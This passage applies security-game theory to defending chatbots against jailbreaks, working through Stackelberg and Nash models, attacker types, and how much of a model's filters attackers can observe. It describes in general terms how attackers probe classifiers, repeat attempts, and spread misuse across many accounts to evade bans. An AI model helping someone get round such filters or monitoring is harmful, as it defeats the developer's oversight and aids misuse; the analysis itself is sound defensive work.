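A defender who can choose a separate reply for every prompt may still gain from commitment if the game is general-sum. In the earlier two-by-two game, leaving suspicious sessions alone is the developer's best response to every attacker, yet the developer does better by committing to investigate half of them. Similarly, the policy $\pi^*$ can be the best response to every attacker without being the best commitment. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, because a reply that is worse for the defender is better for the attacker and so doesn't deter attacks.

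### Splitting protection between two kinds of request

Korzhyk and colleagues study a class of general-sum games, which they call security games, in which the two models often lead to the same choice of defender. The attacker picks one target, and the defender spreads limited protection across all of them. Protecting the attacked target must help the defender and hurt the attacker, but their payoffs need not otherwise be opposite. The two-by-two game doesn't qualify, because investigating an attack only adds to the developer's losses.

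Suppose a developer splits one unit of protection between two kinds of request. If it puts $c$ on the first kind, it blocks a share $c$ of attacks there and a share $1-c$ of attacks on the second. A blocked attack gives both sides a payoff of 0.

| | Attacker's gain if unblocked | Defender's loss if unblocked |
|---|---|---|
| First kind | 5 | 10 |
| Second kind | 3 | 1 |

The attacker expects $5(1-c)$ from the first kind and $3c$ from the second. These are equal at $c = 5/8$. If the developer commits to this split and the attacker breaks the tie in the developer's favour, the attacker chooses the second kind and the developer's expected loss is $1 \times 5/8 = 0.625$.

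If both sides choose at once, the developer still puts 5/8 on the first kind. But the attacker must now mix in a way that gives the developer no reason to move its protection. Extra protection on the first kind saves 10 for each attack there, and on the second kind it saves 1. The attacker therefore attacks the first kind with probability 1/11 and the second with probability 10/11. The developer's expected loss is

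$$\tfrac{1}{11}\times 10 \times \tfrac38 + \tfrac{10}{11}\times 1\times\tfrac58 = \tfrac{10}{11} \approx 0.91$$

The two models thus choose the same defender but predict different losses, much as they did in the lethal-dose game.

A developer that doesn't know what attackers want might assume that they gain whatever it loses. It would equalise its losses from the two kinds, $10(1-c)$ and $c$, by putting 10/11 of the protection on the first kind. A real attacker with gains of 5 and 3 would attack the second kind, and the developer would lose 10/11.

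| How the developer models the attacker | Protection on the first kind | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| True gains, attacker sees the split | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| True gains, both choose at once | 5/8 | 10/11 |
| Gains equal to the developer's own losses | 10/11 | 10/11 |

The last split gives the developer a loss of 10/11 whichever kind the attacker chooses, which is more than the Stackelberg loss of 5/8. The 5/8 split has no such guarantee. If an answer of the first kind is worth 6 to the attacker instead of 5, he attacks that kind and the developer loses $10 \times 3/8 = 3.75$. A cautious developer could keep most of the benefit of commitment by putting 0.65 on the first kind. An attacker with gains of 5 and 3 would still choose the second kind, and the developer would lose 0.65, but if the true gain from the first kind were 6, the attacker would choose the first.

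Planning for the worst case can also leave the defender worse off. In another example from Korzhyk and colleagues, an attack on the second target would hurt the defender so much that a worst-case planner guards it and leaves the first exposed. The attacker prefers the first target whether or not it is guarded, so the planner loses 1, when it would have lost nothing by guarding the first target.

### Why the strategies coincide

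Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in any security game the defender's Nash strategies are exactly its minimax strategies, those that minimize the attacker's best possible payoff. The proof compares the game with a zero-sum version in which the attacker's payoffs are the same and the defender's are their negatives.

Write $a_i$ for the probability of an attack on target $i$, and $D_i$ and $A_i$ for what protection there gains the defender and costs the attacker. If the defender changes its coverage from $c'$ to $c$, its payoff changes by

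$$\sum_i a_i\,(c_i - c'_i)\,D_i$$

In the twin, against attack probabilities $\bar a_i$, the change is

$$\sum_i \bar a_i\,(c_i - c'_i)\,A_i$$

If $\bar a_i$ is proportional to $a_i D_i / A_i$, the second sum is a positive multiple of the first, so the defender ranks its options the same way in both games. The attacker has the same payoffs in both games and attacks the same targets with positive probability, so it is still playing a best response. The defender therefore has the same Nash strategies in both games, and in the zero-sum twin these are also its minimax strategies.

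In the twin, the attacker's probabilities for the two kinds of request change from 1/11 and 10/11 to 3/8 and 5/8, while the developer's split stays at 5/8. The twin has to keep the attacker's payoffs. Training methods that negate the defender's reward, such as Self-RedTeam, keep the defender's payoffs instead, which in this example leads to the 10/11 split.

The proof also shows that equilibria in security games are interchangeable, as they are in zero-sum games, so a developer can prepare a defence without guessing which equilibrium the attackers are playing.

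The result for Stackelberg strategies needs one more assumption. In many security games, a single resource protects several targets together, as when an air marshal who flies out and back protects both flights. Korzhyk and colleagues assume that the defender may instead use the resource to protect any subset of those targets. Every strong Stackelberg strategy is then also a minimax strategy, and therefore a Nash strategy.

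The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best commitment left the attacker with more than the minimax payoff. The defender could instead start from a minimax strategy and reduce protection only on the targets the attacker liked best under that commitment, until each was worth slightly more to him than the minimax payoff. The attacker would still like these targets best, but they would be worth less to him than under the original commitment. They must therefore have more protection than they had under it, which is better for the defender, so the original commitment was not the best. The defender can reduce protection on these targets alone only if the defender can use part of a bundle.

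Single-target patrols like those at Los Angeles airport meet this assumption automatically. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that when patrols are interchangeable, the defender normally has just one optimal strategy, which is the same in both models. Air marshals meet the assumption less well, because they have to complete their tours.

### What happens when protection comes in bundles

An example with four targets shows how much a bundle can matter. The defender has one patrol, which can protect targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together.

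| Target | Defender's payoff, protected | Defender's payoff, unprotected | Attacker's payoff, protected | Attacker's payoff, unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The defender wants the attacker to choose target 1, and the attacker never prefers targets 3 or 4. If the patrol covers the first pair with probability $p$, the attacker expects $5-3p$ from target 1 and $4-p$ from target 2. He prefers target 1 when $p$ is below 1/2 and is indifferent at 1/2. The best commitment is therefore $p = 1/2$, where the attack falls on target 1 and the defender earns $9 + \tfrac12 = 9.5$.

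If both sides choose at the same time, protecting the first pair more often raises the defender's payoff whether the attacker chooses target 1 or target 2, so the defender sets $p = 1$. The attacker then gets 2 from target 1 and 3 from target 2, so it chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2.

If the defender plays the Stackelberg strategy against an attacker who can't see it and who attacks target 2, the defender earns −2.5. Compared with playing the Nash strategy, the defender risks losing half a point for the chance to gain 11.5. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the loss from this mistake is always so small.

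Suppose next that the patrol can protect target 2 alone. The defender can then cover target 2 all the time and target 1 two thirds of the time. The attacker gets 3 from either target, and if he breaks the tie in the defender's favour, the defender earns about 9.67. By the theorem, this strategy is also part of a Nash equilibrium. But in that equilibrium the attacker hits target 2 and the defender still earns −2, because if the attacker ever hit target 1, the defender would want to protect it more. Splitting the bundle removes the conflict over which strategy to choose, but the defender still does far better when the attacker can see the defence.

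To find out how often bundles matter, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games for each of many settings, with ten targets per game and whole-number payoffs between −10 and 10. They computed a Stackelberg strategy for each game and tested whether any attacker strategy would form a Nash equilibrium with it. With single-target patrols and one attack, such an attacker strategy always existed, as the theorem requires. With bundles of two or three targets that the defender couldn't split, the Stackelberg strategy was not part of any Nash equilibrium in fewer than 6% of games. That share dropped to zero as the defender got more bundles to choose from. Random payoffs may not resemble real ones, but the results suggest that conflicts like the one in the table are unusual when the attacker hits a single target.

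### Bundles in safety training

Korzhyk and colleagues write about patrols, so applying the idea to language models takes some interpretation. The closest counterpart to a bundle is a change that hardens the model against several kinds of request and can't be limited to one of them. For example, training a model to recognize harmful requests framed as fiction might make it refuse such requests for both malware and insults. A developer might prefer weaker protection against insults, so that attackers who would settle for either don't turn to malware. That may not be possible if the same weights handle both. A separate filter for each topic comes closer to letting the developer protect against one without the other.

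The analogy is weakest on over-refusal. In a security game, the defender has limited protection, but adding more to a target never hurts the defender. A chatbot that refuses more requests of some kind also turns away harmless users, whether or not anyone attacks. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a developer that weighs safety against usefulness, even though the two models happened to agree in the lethal-dose game.

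### Attackers who want several things

The two models agree much less reliably when the attacker can hit several targets at once. In one example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the defender can protect one of three targets and the attacker hits two.

| Target | Defender's payoff, protected | Defender's payoff, unprotected | Attacker's payoff, protected | Attacker's payoff, unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
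| 1 | 0 | −2 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | −9 | −10 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The attacker always hits target 1. In the simultaneous game, the defender therefore always protects target 1, since protection saves 2 there and at most 1 elsewhere. The second attack falls on target 2, and the defender's payoff is $0 - 10 = -10$.

A defender that commits first can influence where the second attack goes. If it protects target 2 half the time, the attacker expects 3 from either target 2 or target 3, and he breaks the tie by choosing target 3. The defender puts the other half of its protection on target 1 and gets a payoff of $-1 - 1 = -2$. Protecting target 2 achieves little if someone attacks it anyway, but is very useful if attackers can see the protection and go elsewhere.

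In the random games with two or three simultaneous attacks, the defender's Stackelberg strategy was often not part of any Nash equilibrium. This happened across a wide range of settings, even when each patrol covered only one target. The models still agree in some cases, such as when all the targets are interchangeable and the defender should protect them equally under either model.

A person who wants answers to several different harmful questions is an attacker with several targets, so a developer that faces people with long lists of harmful requests can't assume that the two models yield the same defender. The one-target analysis still applies to a crowd of people who all want the same answer, because each of them picks the most attractive target separately.

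## Attackers with different aims and budgets

People who try to misuse a public chatbot want different answers, and some can spend far more than others to get them. The developer still has to choose one set of weights and filters for all of them.

### Who attacks

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of the company's Claude models that its staff disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals after money, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and people with political motives. The cases cover hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and the collection of Claude's answers to train rival models.

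Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable or new and warns that they aren't typical, so they don't show what share of attackers belongs to each group. Its list of actors also leaves out people who try a jailbreak out of curiosity, who may well be the largest group. Some of these operations may not have needed a jailbreak, because a model can help with a harmless-looking part of a harmful project.

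Reported cases show that attackers have very different aims. Punto Informatico's *Claude usato per sviluppare armi, sorveglianza e truffe* describes a Chinese group that used Claude to write more than 20 dating apps and to play a character who talked users into paying. According to The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance*, a group in Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets.

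An attacker's gain also need not match the harm done. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators of one campaign asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. People who answer to a client or a superior may gain from looking influential even if they have done no damage.

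Attackers' costs vary too. Companies that collect Claude's answers for training use networks of fake accounts, some with stolen credit cards, according to Punto Informatico. When the card is stolen, someone else pays for the queries. A ban on one account matters little because the company has others.

Skill and patience affect the payoffs in different ways. Suppose that each attempt costs an attacker $k$ and works with probability $s$, independently of the others, and that he stops once he succeeds. He pays $k/s$ on average for each success, so an answer worth $g$ to him justifies an attack only if $g > k/s$. More skill raises $s$ and makes more attacks worthwhile. Patience, the number of attempts $n$ that he is prepared to make, doesn't enter this condition, but it determines how often he gets through in the end:

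$$1-(1-s)^n$$

If one attempt in 100 works, a curious user who gives up after three attempts succeeds 3% of the time, while a group that makes 300 attempts succeeds 95% of the time.

Some people who break a model help its developer, such as researchers who report the weaknesses they find. Others are hard to classify. The Tribune reports that several of Anthropic's biological cases involved working scientists, and that the company couldn't always tell whether their work was legitimate. Telling a nurse from a poisoner poses the same problem, but the stakes are much higher in the biological cases.

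### One commitment and many best responses

A *Bayesian Stackelberg game* is a Stackelberg game in which the leader doesn't know which type of follower it will face. It has a *prior*, a probability $p_l$ for each type $l$. The defender commits to a single mixed strategy $x$ for all types. Each type sees $x$ and plays its own best response. If type $l$ chooses action $j$ when the defender chooses $i$, the defender gets $R^l_{ij}$ and the attacker gets $C^l_{ij}$. The defender's problem is

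$$\max_x \sum_l p_l \sum_i x_i\, R^l_{i\,j_l(x)} \quad \text{where} \quad j_l(x) \in \arg\max_j \sum_i x_i\, C^l_{ij}$$

An attacker with several equally good options chooses the one best for the defender, as in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The defender's payoff depends on the attacker's type because some attackers can do more harm than others with the same answer.

### A minority that wants only one thing

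In the earlier example, a developer divides one unit of protection between two kinds of request. The developer loses 10 from an unblocked attack of the first kind and 1 from an unblocked attack of the second. Against a single attacker who would settle for either kind, the developer does best to put 5/8 of the protection on the first, which steers the attacker to the second.

Now suppose that a share $p$ of attackers want only the first kind. They attack it however well the developer protects it. The other attackers are still flexible and choose the second kind as long as the protection $c$ on the first is at least 5/8. In that range the developer's expected loss is

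$$10p(1-c) + (1-p)c = 10p + (1-11p)\,c$$

When the share $c$ is below 5/8, every attacker chooses the first kind and the loss exceeds 3.75, so the developer never sets $c$ that low. Above 5/8, the loss is linear in $c$. It rises with $c$ if $p$ is less than 1/11, which makes 5/8 the best choice, and falls if $p$ is more than 1/11, which makes 1 the best choice. The best defence therefore jumps from 5/8 to 1 as $p$ passes 1/11. At $p = 0.2$, the developer loses 0.8 with $c = 1$ and 1.25 with $c = 5/8$.

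The simultaneous game has the same threshold. In that game, the developer is indifferent about moving its protection when one attack in 11 falls on the first kind. If fewer than one attacker in 11 is single-minded, some flexible attackers choose the first kind to make up the difference, and the developer chooses 5/8 and loses 10/11. If more than one in 11 is single-minded, the developer protects only the first kind, the flexible attackers choose the second, and the loss is $1-p$, as in the Stackelberg game.

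The two models therefore still give the defender the same strategy, but moving first becomes less valuable as $p$ grows. Commitment saves the developer 0.28 when every attacker is flexible and nothing once $p$ reaches 1/11. It helps by steering attackers towards the less harmful request, which doesn't work on single-minded attackers.

### Computing the best commitment

With one type of attacker, a computer can find the defender's best commitment quickly. For each action the attacker might take, it solves a linear program (an optimisation in which every formula is a weighted sum) to find the defender's best strategy among those that make this action a best response, and then it keeps the best result. With several types, it would have to solve a linear program for every combination of the types' responses. If 14 types of burglar can each choose among four houses, there are $4^{14}$ combinations,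 or about 268 million.

Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, avoid listing the combinations. Their method, DOBSS, uses one yes-or-no variable $q^l_j$ for each type and action, or 56 in the burglar example, which equals 1 if type $l$ chooses action $j$. The problem becomes

$$\max_{x,q,a} \; \sum_i \sum_l \sum_j p_l\, R^l_{ij}\, x_i\, q^l_j$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad 0 \le a_l - \sum_i C^l_{ij}\, x_i \le (1-q^l_j)\,M \quad \text{for all } l, j$$

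with $\sum_i x_i = 1$, $x_i \ge 0$ and $\sum_j q^l_j = 1$ for each type. Here $a_l$ is the most that type $l$ can get, and $M$ is a very large number. The left-hand inequality ensures that no action gives the attacker more than $a_l$. If $q^l_j = 1$, the right-hand side is 0, so the chosen action must give exactly $a_l$ and is a best response. If $q^l_j = 0$, the right-hand side is so large that it rules nothing out.

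The objective still multiplies two unknowns, $x_i$ and $q^l_j$. DOBSS replaces each product with a new variable, $z^l_{ij} = x_i q^l_j$, and rewrites the constraints to match. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve.

Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on a security patrol facing burglars who differed in how much they valued each house's contents and how much they minded getting caught. With two houses and 14 types of burglar, DOBSS took less than 0.1 seconds and older exact methods took about 1,000 seconds. With four houses, the older methods could handle only five types within half an hour, while DOBSS solved 14 in under 400 seconds. DOBSS became the core of ARMOR, the Los Angeles airport program.

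The tests also compared the defender's best commitment with its best Nash equilibrium. With two or three houses, the equilibrium strategy was as good as the commitment. With four houses, it was almost 8% worse on average, in the cases small enough for the Nash method to finish. So the order of moves can matter when attackers vary, although these games used made-up payoffs with random variation.

DOBSS can still take exponentially long in the worst case, and this is probably unavoidable. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. If no payoff to the defender is negative, a simple way to approximate the optimum is to pick one of the $\tau$ attacker types at random and play the best commitment against it, which guarantees $1/\tau$ of the best payoff on average.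 Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala prove in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (2009) that no efficient method can guarantee a substantially larger share in general unless P = NP, even if attackers have only two actions.

The proof turns a known hard problem, finding the largest group of points in a network with no two directly linked, into a game. Each point becomes a type of attacker, and the defender can't get two linked types to behave as it wants at the same time. The hard part is choosing which types to influence and which to give up on. A developer that recognises only three or four types can check every combination, so the hardness result matters less to it than the difficulty of estimating each type's payoffs.

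### Planning without knowing the mix

A developer without a reliable prior could plan for the worst type instead. In the example with two kinds of request, single-minded attackers cause a loss of $10(1-c)$ and flexible ones cause a loss of $c$, provided $c$ is at least 5/8. The larger of these two losses is smallest at $c = 10/11$, where both equal 10/11. The table gives the expected loss for different true values of $p$.

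| Protection on the first kind | $p=0$ | $p=0.05$ | $p=0.2$ | $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/8, best if $p$ is below 1/11 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.25 | 2.19 |
| 10/11, best for the worst type | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1, best if $p$ is above 1/11 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A developer that believes $p$ is 0.05 when it is 0.2 loses 0.45 more than necessary. The opposite mistake adds only 0.17 to its loss. Because the loss for any fixed split is linear in $p$, a developer that is unsure about $p$ can choose its split using only the average. If it thinks 0.02 and 0.2 are equally likely, the average is 0.11, and it should protect only the first kind.

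Planning for the worst type is computationally even harder than planning with a prior. Letchford and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always distinguish games where the defender can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 from games where it can guarantee only 0. Finding the best worst-case strategy is also NP-hard when the defender knows each of the attacker's payoffs only to within a range.

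Another approach keeps a single type but assumes that attackers make mistakes. In a *quantal response* model, an attacker chooses better options more often, but not always. A flexible attacker expects $5(1-c) - 3c = 5-8c$ more from the first kind than from the second, and chooses it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(5-8c)}}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means fewer mistakes. At $c = 5/8$ he is indifferent and chooses at random, so the developer's loss is 2.19 instead of the 0.63 it expected from a well-behaved tie. If $\lambda = 5$, an attacker who expects 0.2 more from one kind picks it 73% of the time. The developer then does best to put about 0.735 on the first kind, for a loss of 0.76.

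Korzhyk and colleagues note that models of imperfect attackers also guard against errors in estimating the attackers' payoffs, and that is true here. With 0.735 on the first kind, a perfectly rational flexible attacker would still choose the second even if he valued the first at 8 instead of 5. The extra margin helps much less against single-minded attackers. If they make up a fifth of the total and the rest choose perfectly, the developer loses 1.12 at 0.735, compared with 1.25 at 5/8.

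These calculations leave out over-refusal, which can be quantified in the lethal-dose game. Suppose a share $w$ of the attackers are keen and gain 20 from an answer instead of 4, with all other payoffs unchanged. Refusing 75% of the time still deters the others, but deterring everyone now takes a 95% refusal rate. The developer gets $0.25(1-5w)$ at the 75% rate and 0.05 at the 95% rate, so it should tolerate the keen attackers if $w$ is below 0.16.

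| How the developer plans | Refusal rate | Harmless users answered | Payoff if 10% are keen | Payoff if 40% are keen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior that 10% are keen | 75% | 25% | 0.125 | −0.25 |
| Worst case over both types | 95% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All gain 4 but make mistakes ($\lambda=5$) | 88% | 12% | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The payoffs assume that attackers choose perfectly. The plan based on the prior does best if the prior is right and worst if it badly understates the number of keen attackers. The worst-case plan never loses, but it turns away 19 out of 20 harmless users.

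The worst-case plan also depends heavily on which types the developer lists. If the list includes a dangerous attacker who pays nothing per try, perhaps because he uses stolen cards, no refusal rate below 100% deters him, and the plan is to refuse everyone. A curious user may be just as hard to deter, but he does so little harm that the developer can ignore him. To be useful, the list therefore has to include how much damage each type would do as well as what would deter it.

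### Learning who attacks

A developer can estimate the mix of attacker types from the attacks. Letchford and colleagues propose finding two defender strategies such that only one type of attacker changes target when the defender switches between them. The defender plays each for a while, and the share of attacks that moves to another target is that type's share of the population. Here, the developer would protect the first kind of request at slightly below 5/8 for a while, then slightly above. Only the flexible attackers would switch, so the share of attacks on the first kind would fall from 1 to $p$.

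If the defender knows each type's payoffs and the types arrive at random in fixed proportions, two such periods per type are enough to find the best commitment. But the experiment can cause large losses. While protection is just below 5/8, every attacker chooses the more harmful request and the developer's loss is about 3.75. Letchford and colleagues concede that such losses may be too high in security. They also assume that attackers don't try to mislead the defender. A chatbot's developer may also fail to notice successful jailbreaks.

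A developer can learn about an individual attacker who keeps coming back. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) studies a leader that can change its strategy over repeated play against one follower. The leader benefits from changing its strategy because doing so helps it learn the follower's type. If it already knew the type, a fixed strategy would be optimal. In cases of biological misuse, Anthropic banned accounts and also used firm refusals, weaker models and monitoring, which tailors the defence to what it has learned about a user. But an attacker can make this harder by spreading his work over many accounts. The Tribune reports that two linked units in Iran used 16 accounts.

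Self-RedTeam and AdvGame each give their attacker model a single reward design, so they don't represent a population with different aims and costs. A Bayesian version would train several attackers with separate rewards and draw each with its prior probability. Small errors in these probabilities could greatly change the best defence. In the example with two kinds of request, increasing the single-minded attackers' share of training rounds from 8% to 10% would raise the best protection on the first kind from 5/8 to 1.

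## What attackers can observe before they attack

Most people who attack a chatbot see less of its defences than the Stackelberg model assumes and more than the simultaneous model does. How much they can learn depends on their access, the resources they need to probe the defences, and how long the defences stay the same afterwards.

### Five kinds of access

A user who gets only text replies sees samples from the policy. He can send one prompt 100 times and count the refusals, but that tells him little about other prompts. This may be enough, because he needs only one prompt that works. Someone can watch an airport checkpoint without attacking it, but sending a harmful request is both an observation and an attack. The attacker learns something if the request fails and gets the answer if it succeeds.

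Attackers have a less direct view of filters. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described classifiers, separate AI systems that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests. Attackers can't inspect the classifiers, but Anthropic tells users whenever the switch happens. This lets honest users know which model is answering, but it also lets attackers know that a classifier stopped them.

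Probing the defence is also riskier for an attacker in this regime, because the developer can watch. Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. It thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. In one internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns and could restart or rewind whenever a filter blocked it. A real attacker who tried this would leave a long record and might lose their account.

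With fine-tuning through an API, a customer uploads training examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them. The customer never sees the weights, but he chooses how the policy changes, so the developer can no longer commit the copy to the original model's refusals. It can commit only to rules about which data to accept and filters on the copy's replies. The attacker has to pay for a training run and submit data that the developer can inspect before training.

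Some developers offer vetted customers a less restricted version of a model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, the two have identical weights. Fable is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards in certain fields for approved people and organisations. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain US organisations could use Mythos at launch. Vetting eases the problem of the nurse and the poisoner, because fewer poisoners remain among those who ask. But an attacker who obtained a vetted account could learn what the model itself refuses on subjects where the filters normally intervene.

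A defender's policy can vary between deployments of the same model weights. Mythos 5.1, for example, handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where it receives extra safety instructions. An attacker who studies the model elsewhere therefore sees a slightly different policy from the one used on the website.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can compute the probability of any reply to any prompt. They can observe the whole policy and search for jailbreaks without the developer noticing.

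| Access | What the attacker sees | Cost of a look | Can the developer change the defence afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text replies | Samples from the policy | One query | Yes |
| Replies behind filters, with bans | Samples from the model and filters combined | A query and some risk to the account | Yes, and its logs show what to fix |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Samples from a copy he has altered | A training run and a file the developer can inspect | Yes, and it can delete the copy |
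| Vetted access | Samples with fewer filters in the way | Passing the vetting | Yes, and it can withdraw access |
| Open weights | The whole policy | A download and computing time | Not in copies already downloaded |

### Commitment seen through noise

In every regime but the last, attackers see the defence imperfectly. Bagwell's *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) found that even slight noise in what the follower sees can eliminate the leader's advantage. The earlier two-by-two game shows why. The developer gets 3 if it doesn't investigate sessions (a) and nobody attacks. Investigating (b) lowers its payoff by 1, and an attack lowers it by 2. The attacker gets 1 if it attacks when the developer doesn't investigate or stays away when the developer does, and 0 otherwise.

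Suppose the developer must choose whether to investigate, without randomising, and the attacker gets a report of that choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If the report were always right, the developer would investigate, the attacker would stay away, and the developer would earn 2. With the noisy report, an attacker who is sure that the developer investigates will treat any report to the contrary as an error and stay away. The developer could then stop investigating and earn 3. The attacker can foresee this, so investigating for certain is not an equilibrium. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is the one from the simultaneous game, where the developer earns 1.

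Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the result depends on ruling out mixed strategies. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. If the report is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the developer investigates with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The attacker stays away after a report of b, and after a report of a he still stays away with probability

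$$\frac{1-4\varepsilon}{2-4\varepsilon}$$

This is 49% at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, where the developer earns 1.99, and 37.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, where the developer earns 1.875. Because the developer now does sometimes leave sessions alone, the attacker has reason to take seriously a report that it has done so.

The formula comes from *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998), which tested the two predictions on students in Berlin. The game in the experiment has the same incentives as the one above. (Adding 1 to the developer's payoffs and then multiplying by 1.6 gives the leader's.) Each version had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds with a new partner each time. When the report was wrong 1% of the time, the number of leaders who chose the equivalent of b rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. When it was wrong 10% of the time, the number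 rose from 7 to 14. The groups were small, but players moved towards the Stackelberg outcome.

Commitment can lose its value when observation is costly, just as it can when observation is noisy. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader's choice gives both sides the payoffs they would get if that choice were invisible. An attacker who is sure what he would find won't pay to check, and the developer can exploit this. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if players make mistakes. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) lets the follower choose how precise a signal to buy and finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

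Bagwell's argument is weaker for chatbots, for two reasons. First, attackers don't know exactly how a developer weighs safety against usefulness, so they can learn from observing the chatbot. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* studies leaders with private information of this kind, and Korzhyk and colleagues cite it as showing that the leader's advantage then appears even in pure strategies. Second, a chatbot's policy is a set of probabilities that attackers can sample many times, and a thousand replies are harder to dismiss as an error than one odd report.

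### Judging a defence from a few samples

Attackers with only a few samples may misjudge the defence. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, ask how much a defender loses by planning for a fully informed attacker when the actual attacker has seen only $k$ random draws from the defender's strategy. They assume the attacker treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities.

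In a zero-sum security game, the defender's minimax strategy already limits what the attacker can gain from any target. A misinformed attacker may pick a worse target for himself, which only helps the defender. The defender could do better still by exploiting his errors, but the possible gain shrinks as he sees more. With $m$ guards who can each cover up to $d$ targets, the gain is at most of the order of

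$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(mdk)}{k}}$$

on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. For one guard and one target at a time, the proof puts the limit at about 0.45 for 100 observations and 0.06 for 10,000. The number of targets doesn't matter. When the guards can cover very many targets relative to $k$, however, the gain can be close to 0.5.

More observations by the attacker can help the defender, even in a zero-sum game. An, Kempe and colleagues, in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, give an example with one guard and two targets, worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker. An attacker who has seen one day's placement attacks whichever target was unguarded that day, and the defender's best payoff is −0.497. An attacker who has seen two days' placements sometimes finds that each target was guarded once, and then attacks the more valuable one. The defender can exploit this by guarding that target about 61% of the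 time, which raises the defender's payoff to −0.469. An and colleagues warn that tuning the defence in this way could backfire badly if the defender is slightly wrong about how many days the attacker watched.

The guarantee fails in general-sum games. Blum and colleagues construct one in which the defender loses almost 0.5 even when the attacker has many observations. In the lethal-dose game, a misinformed attacker can do more damage than an informed one. Attacking is worthwhile only if the model refuses less than 75% of the time, so a developer that commits to refusing 76% of the time deters informed attackers and gets a payoff of 0.24. But if each attacker has instead read ten random outcomes of other people's attempts, and attacks if at most seven were refusals, about 44% of them will attack at a true refusal rate of 76%. The developer's payoff then falls to −0.29, and its best option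 is to refuse about 91% of the time, for a payoff of 0.07.

Much of the benefit of commitment disappears, and harmless users are worse off. The real effect could be worse, because people report successful jailbreaks more often than failed ones, which makes the model look weaker than it is.

### When only some attackers look

Korzhyk and colleagues propose a game for a defender that doesn't know whether the attacker can see its strategy. The defender commits to a mixed strategy. The attacker sees it with probability $p$ and otherwise sees nothing.

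In the two-by-two game, the Nash strategy of never investigating earns the developer 1. Investigating half of all sessions earns 2.5 from an attacker who sees this and stays away. An attacker who can't look, and who assumes the Nash strategy, attacks anyway, and the developer earns 0.5. On average the even mix earns

$$2.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5 + 2p$$

which is more than 1 if $p$ is above 1/4. The threshold would be the same if attackers who can't look assumed something else. Whatever they do, the even mix costs the developer 0.5 against them, and it gains 1.5 against those who look. So the developer should investigate half of the sessions if more than a quarter of would-be attackers can tell, and none otherwise.

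Korzhyk and colleagues prove that if the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also part of a Nash equilibrium, as in single-target security games with flexible patrols, it remains an equilibrium strategy at every value of $p$. The developer therefore needs to estimate $p$ only in games where the two models give different strategies. Such games are common when attackers want several things.

The solution for intermediate values of $p$ can be strange. *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) gives an example in which the leader has two options, U and D, and the follower has four. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

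| Follower's choice | Leader plays U | Leader plays D |
|---|---|---|
| EL | 9, 10 | 10, 0 |
| L | 0, 9 | 1, 8 |
| R | 1, 8 | 0, 9 |
| ER | 10, 0 | 9, 10 |

If both sides choose at once, the leader plays U and D with equal probability and earns 0.5. If the follower always sees the commitment, the leader can play U with probability 8/9, the follower responds with EL, and the leader earns about 9.11. The leader can earn the same amount by playing D with probability 8/9 instead.

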